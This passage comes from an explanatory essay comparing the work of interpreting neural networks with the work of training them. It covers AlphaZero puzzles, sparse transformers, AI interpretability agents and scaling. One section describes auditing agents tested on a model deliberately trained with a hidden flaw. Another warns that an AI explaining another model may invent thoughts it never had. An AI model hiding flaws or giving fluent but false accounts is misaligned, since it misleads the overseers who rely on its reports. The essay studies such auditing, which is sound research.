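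In the final experiment, four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set than on the first.

The players learned from examples because the concepts had no names or written rules. A player who finds the right move may understand the principle behind it, or may just have become more willing to play moves of that kind. Four players are also too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice.

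Even so, the experiment is some of the better evidence that interpreting a network can be easier than discovering its solution independently. As far as the researchers could tell, strong players had not used these ideas in their games despite centuries of study, yet the grandmasters learned something from a short course of puzzles. However, the course covered only a few concepts, its pupils were among the best players in the world, and it did not produce an account of how AlphaZero plays as a whole.

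### Training networks that are easier to read

Training a network differently can reduce the work needed to explain it. The clearest example is OpenAI's sparse language models, in which researchers found the circuit for closing quotation marks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) compares sparse models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. The researchers pruned both to the smallest parts that could still do a set of simple tasks, and the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

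A circuit with a sixteenth as many parts should take much less than a sixteenth of the work if the reader has to consider how the parts interact. There are 12,720 pairs among 160 parts, but only 45 among 10.

In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger sparse network can make up the loss, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost at least $100 million. Training the sparse model for the sake of an explanation would be worthwhile only if it saved more than $99 million in interpretation.

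The researchers also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Nanda's team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao is more hopeful, and more efficient training could make them practical at that scale.

Explaining a sparse network looks easy if the extra computation that sparse training needs counts as part of training. If that computation counts as part of explaining, then explaining the network takes at least 99 times as much computation as training an ordinary model would have, not counting the work of reading its circuits.

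### Having AI do the interpreting

The other way is to replace the human labour. Language models already suggest labels for features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

AI agents can also carry out whole investigations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could talk to a model, search its training data and inspect its features. The researchers tested the agent on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent identified the cause of the flaw in 10% to 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

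Human teams had previously investigated the same kind of model without being told what was wrong with it. Nanda's team recommends such exercises because they test understanding and have a known answer. But identifying a flaw is easier than explaining the circuit that causes it. An agent can sometimes guess the flaw from the model's conversation alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that it understood the mechanism. Artificial flaws may also be easier to investigate than ones that arose by accident.

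*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes going further and training specialised AI systems to interpret other networks, aiming for superhuman performance at this one job. In the comments on the post, the author says the team is still building a set of tasks for evaluating such assistants and asks readers for suggestions.

An assistant's explanation could also be fluent and wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that when a language model puts another model's activations into words, it may invent thoughts the other model never had. People would need a way to check the explanation without repeating the work. They could have the assistant predict what the model will do on new prompts, or with a certain feature suppressed, and then run the model to see. They could then reject many bad explanations with little work, but more than one explanation may pass, as with the rival accounts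 of small networks.

If such assistants work, explaining a network will be easier to compare with training it, because both will use computation, whereas explaining now takes researchers' time. The success rates so far are too low, and the tasks too narrow, to estimate how much computation a full explanation would take.

### Whether the gap grows with the model

No one seems to have published a measurement of how the work needed to explain a network grows with its size. To make one, researchers would have to choose a fixed standard of explanation, apply it to similar networks of different sizes, and record the hours and computation each took. Existing studies use different methods and standards, and rarely report their total hours or computation.

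The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active for each word or word fragment. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features, but its error was 21.7%, and an average of 235 features were active. So the transcoder for the more capable model used more features, left more unexplained and gave people more to read on each prompt. This is only a small clue, because two models aren't enough to establish a trend and Ameisen and colleagues don't report how much computation went into training either model.

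Whether the work of explaining a network grows faster than the work of training it depends partly on how many features must be examined together, which would need to be measured. Developers have often increased training data in proportion to the number of parameters, in which case a network with 10 times as many parameters takes about 100 times as much computation to train. If the number of features also grows 10-fold, labelling each feature once takes 10 times as much work, which is less than the increase in training computation. Examining every pair of features takes about 100 times as much work, which matches the increase, and examining every group of three takes about 1,000 times as much, which exceeds it.

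Real networks could follow any of these patterns, since most features may never interact. Ameisen and colleagues expect that explaining attention will involve pairs of features, one at the word being processed and one at the word it attends to, and warn that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. They hope that better ways to break down the attention layers will keep the number manageable.
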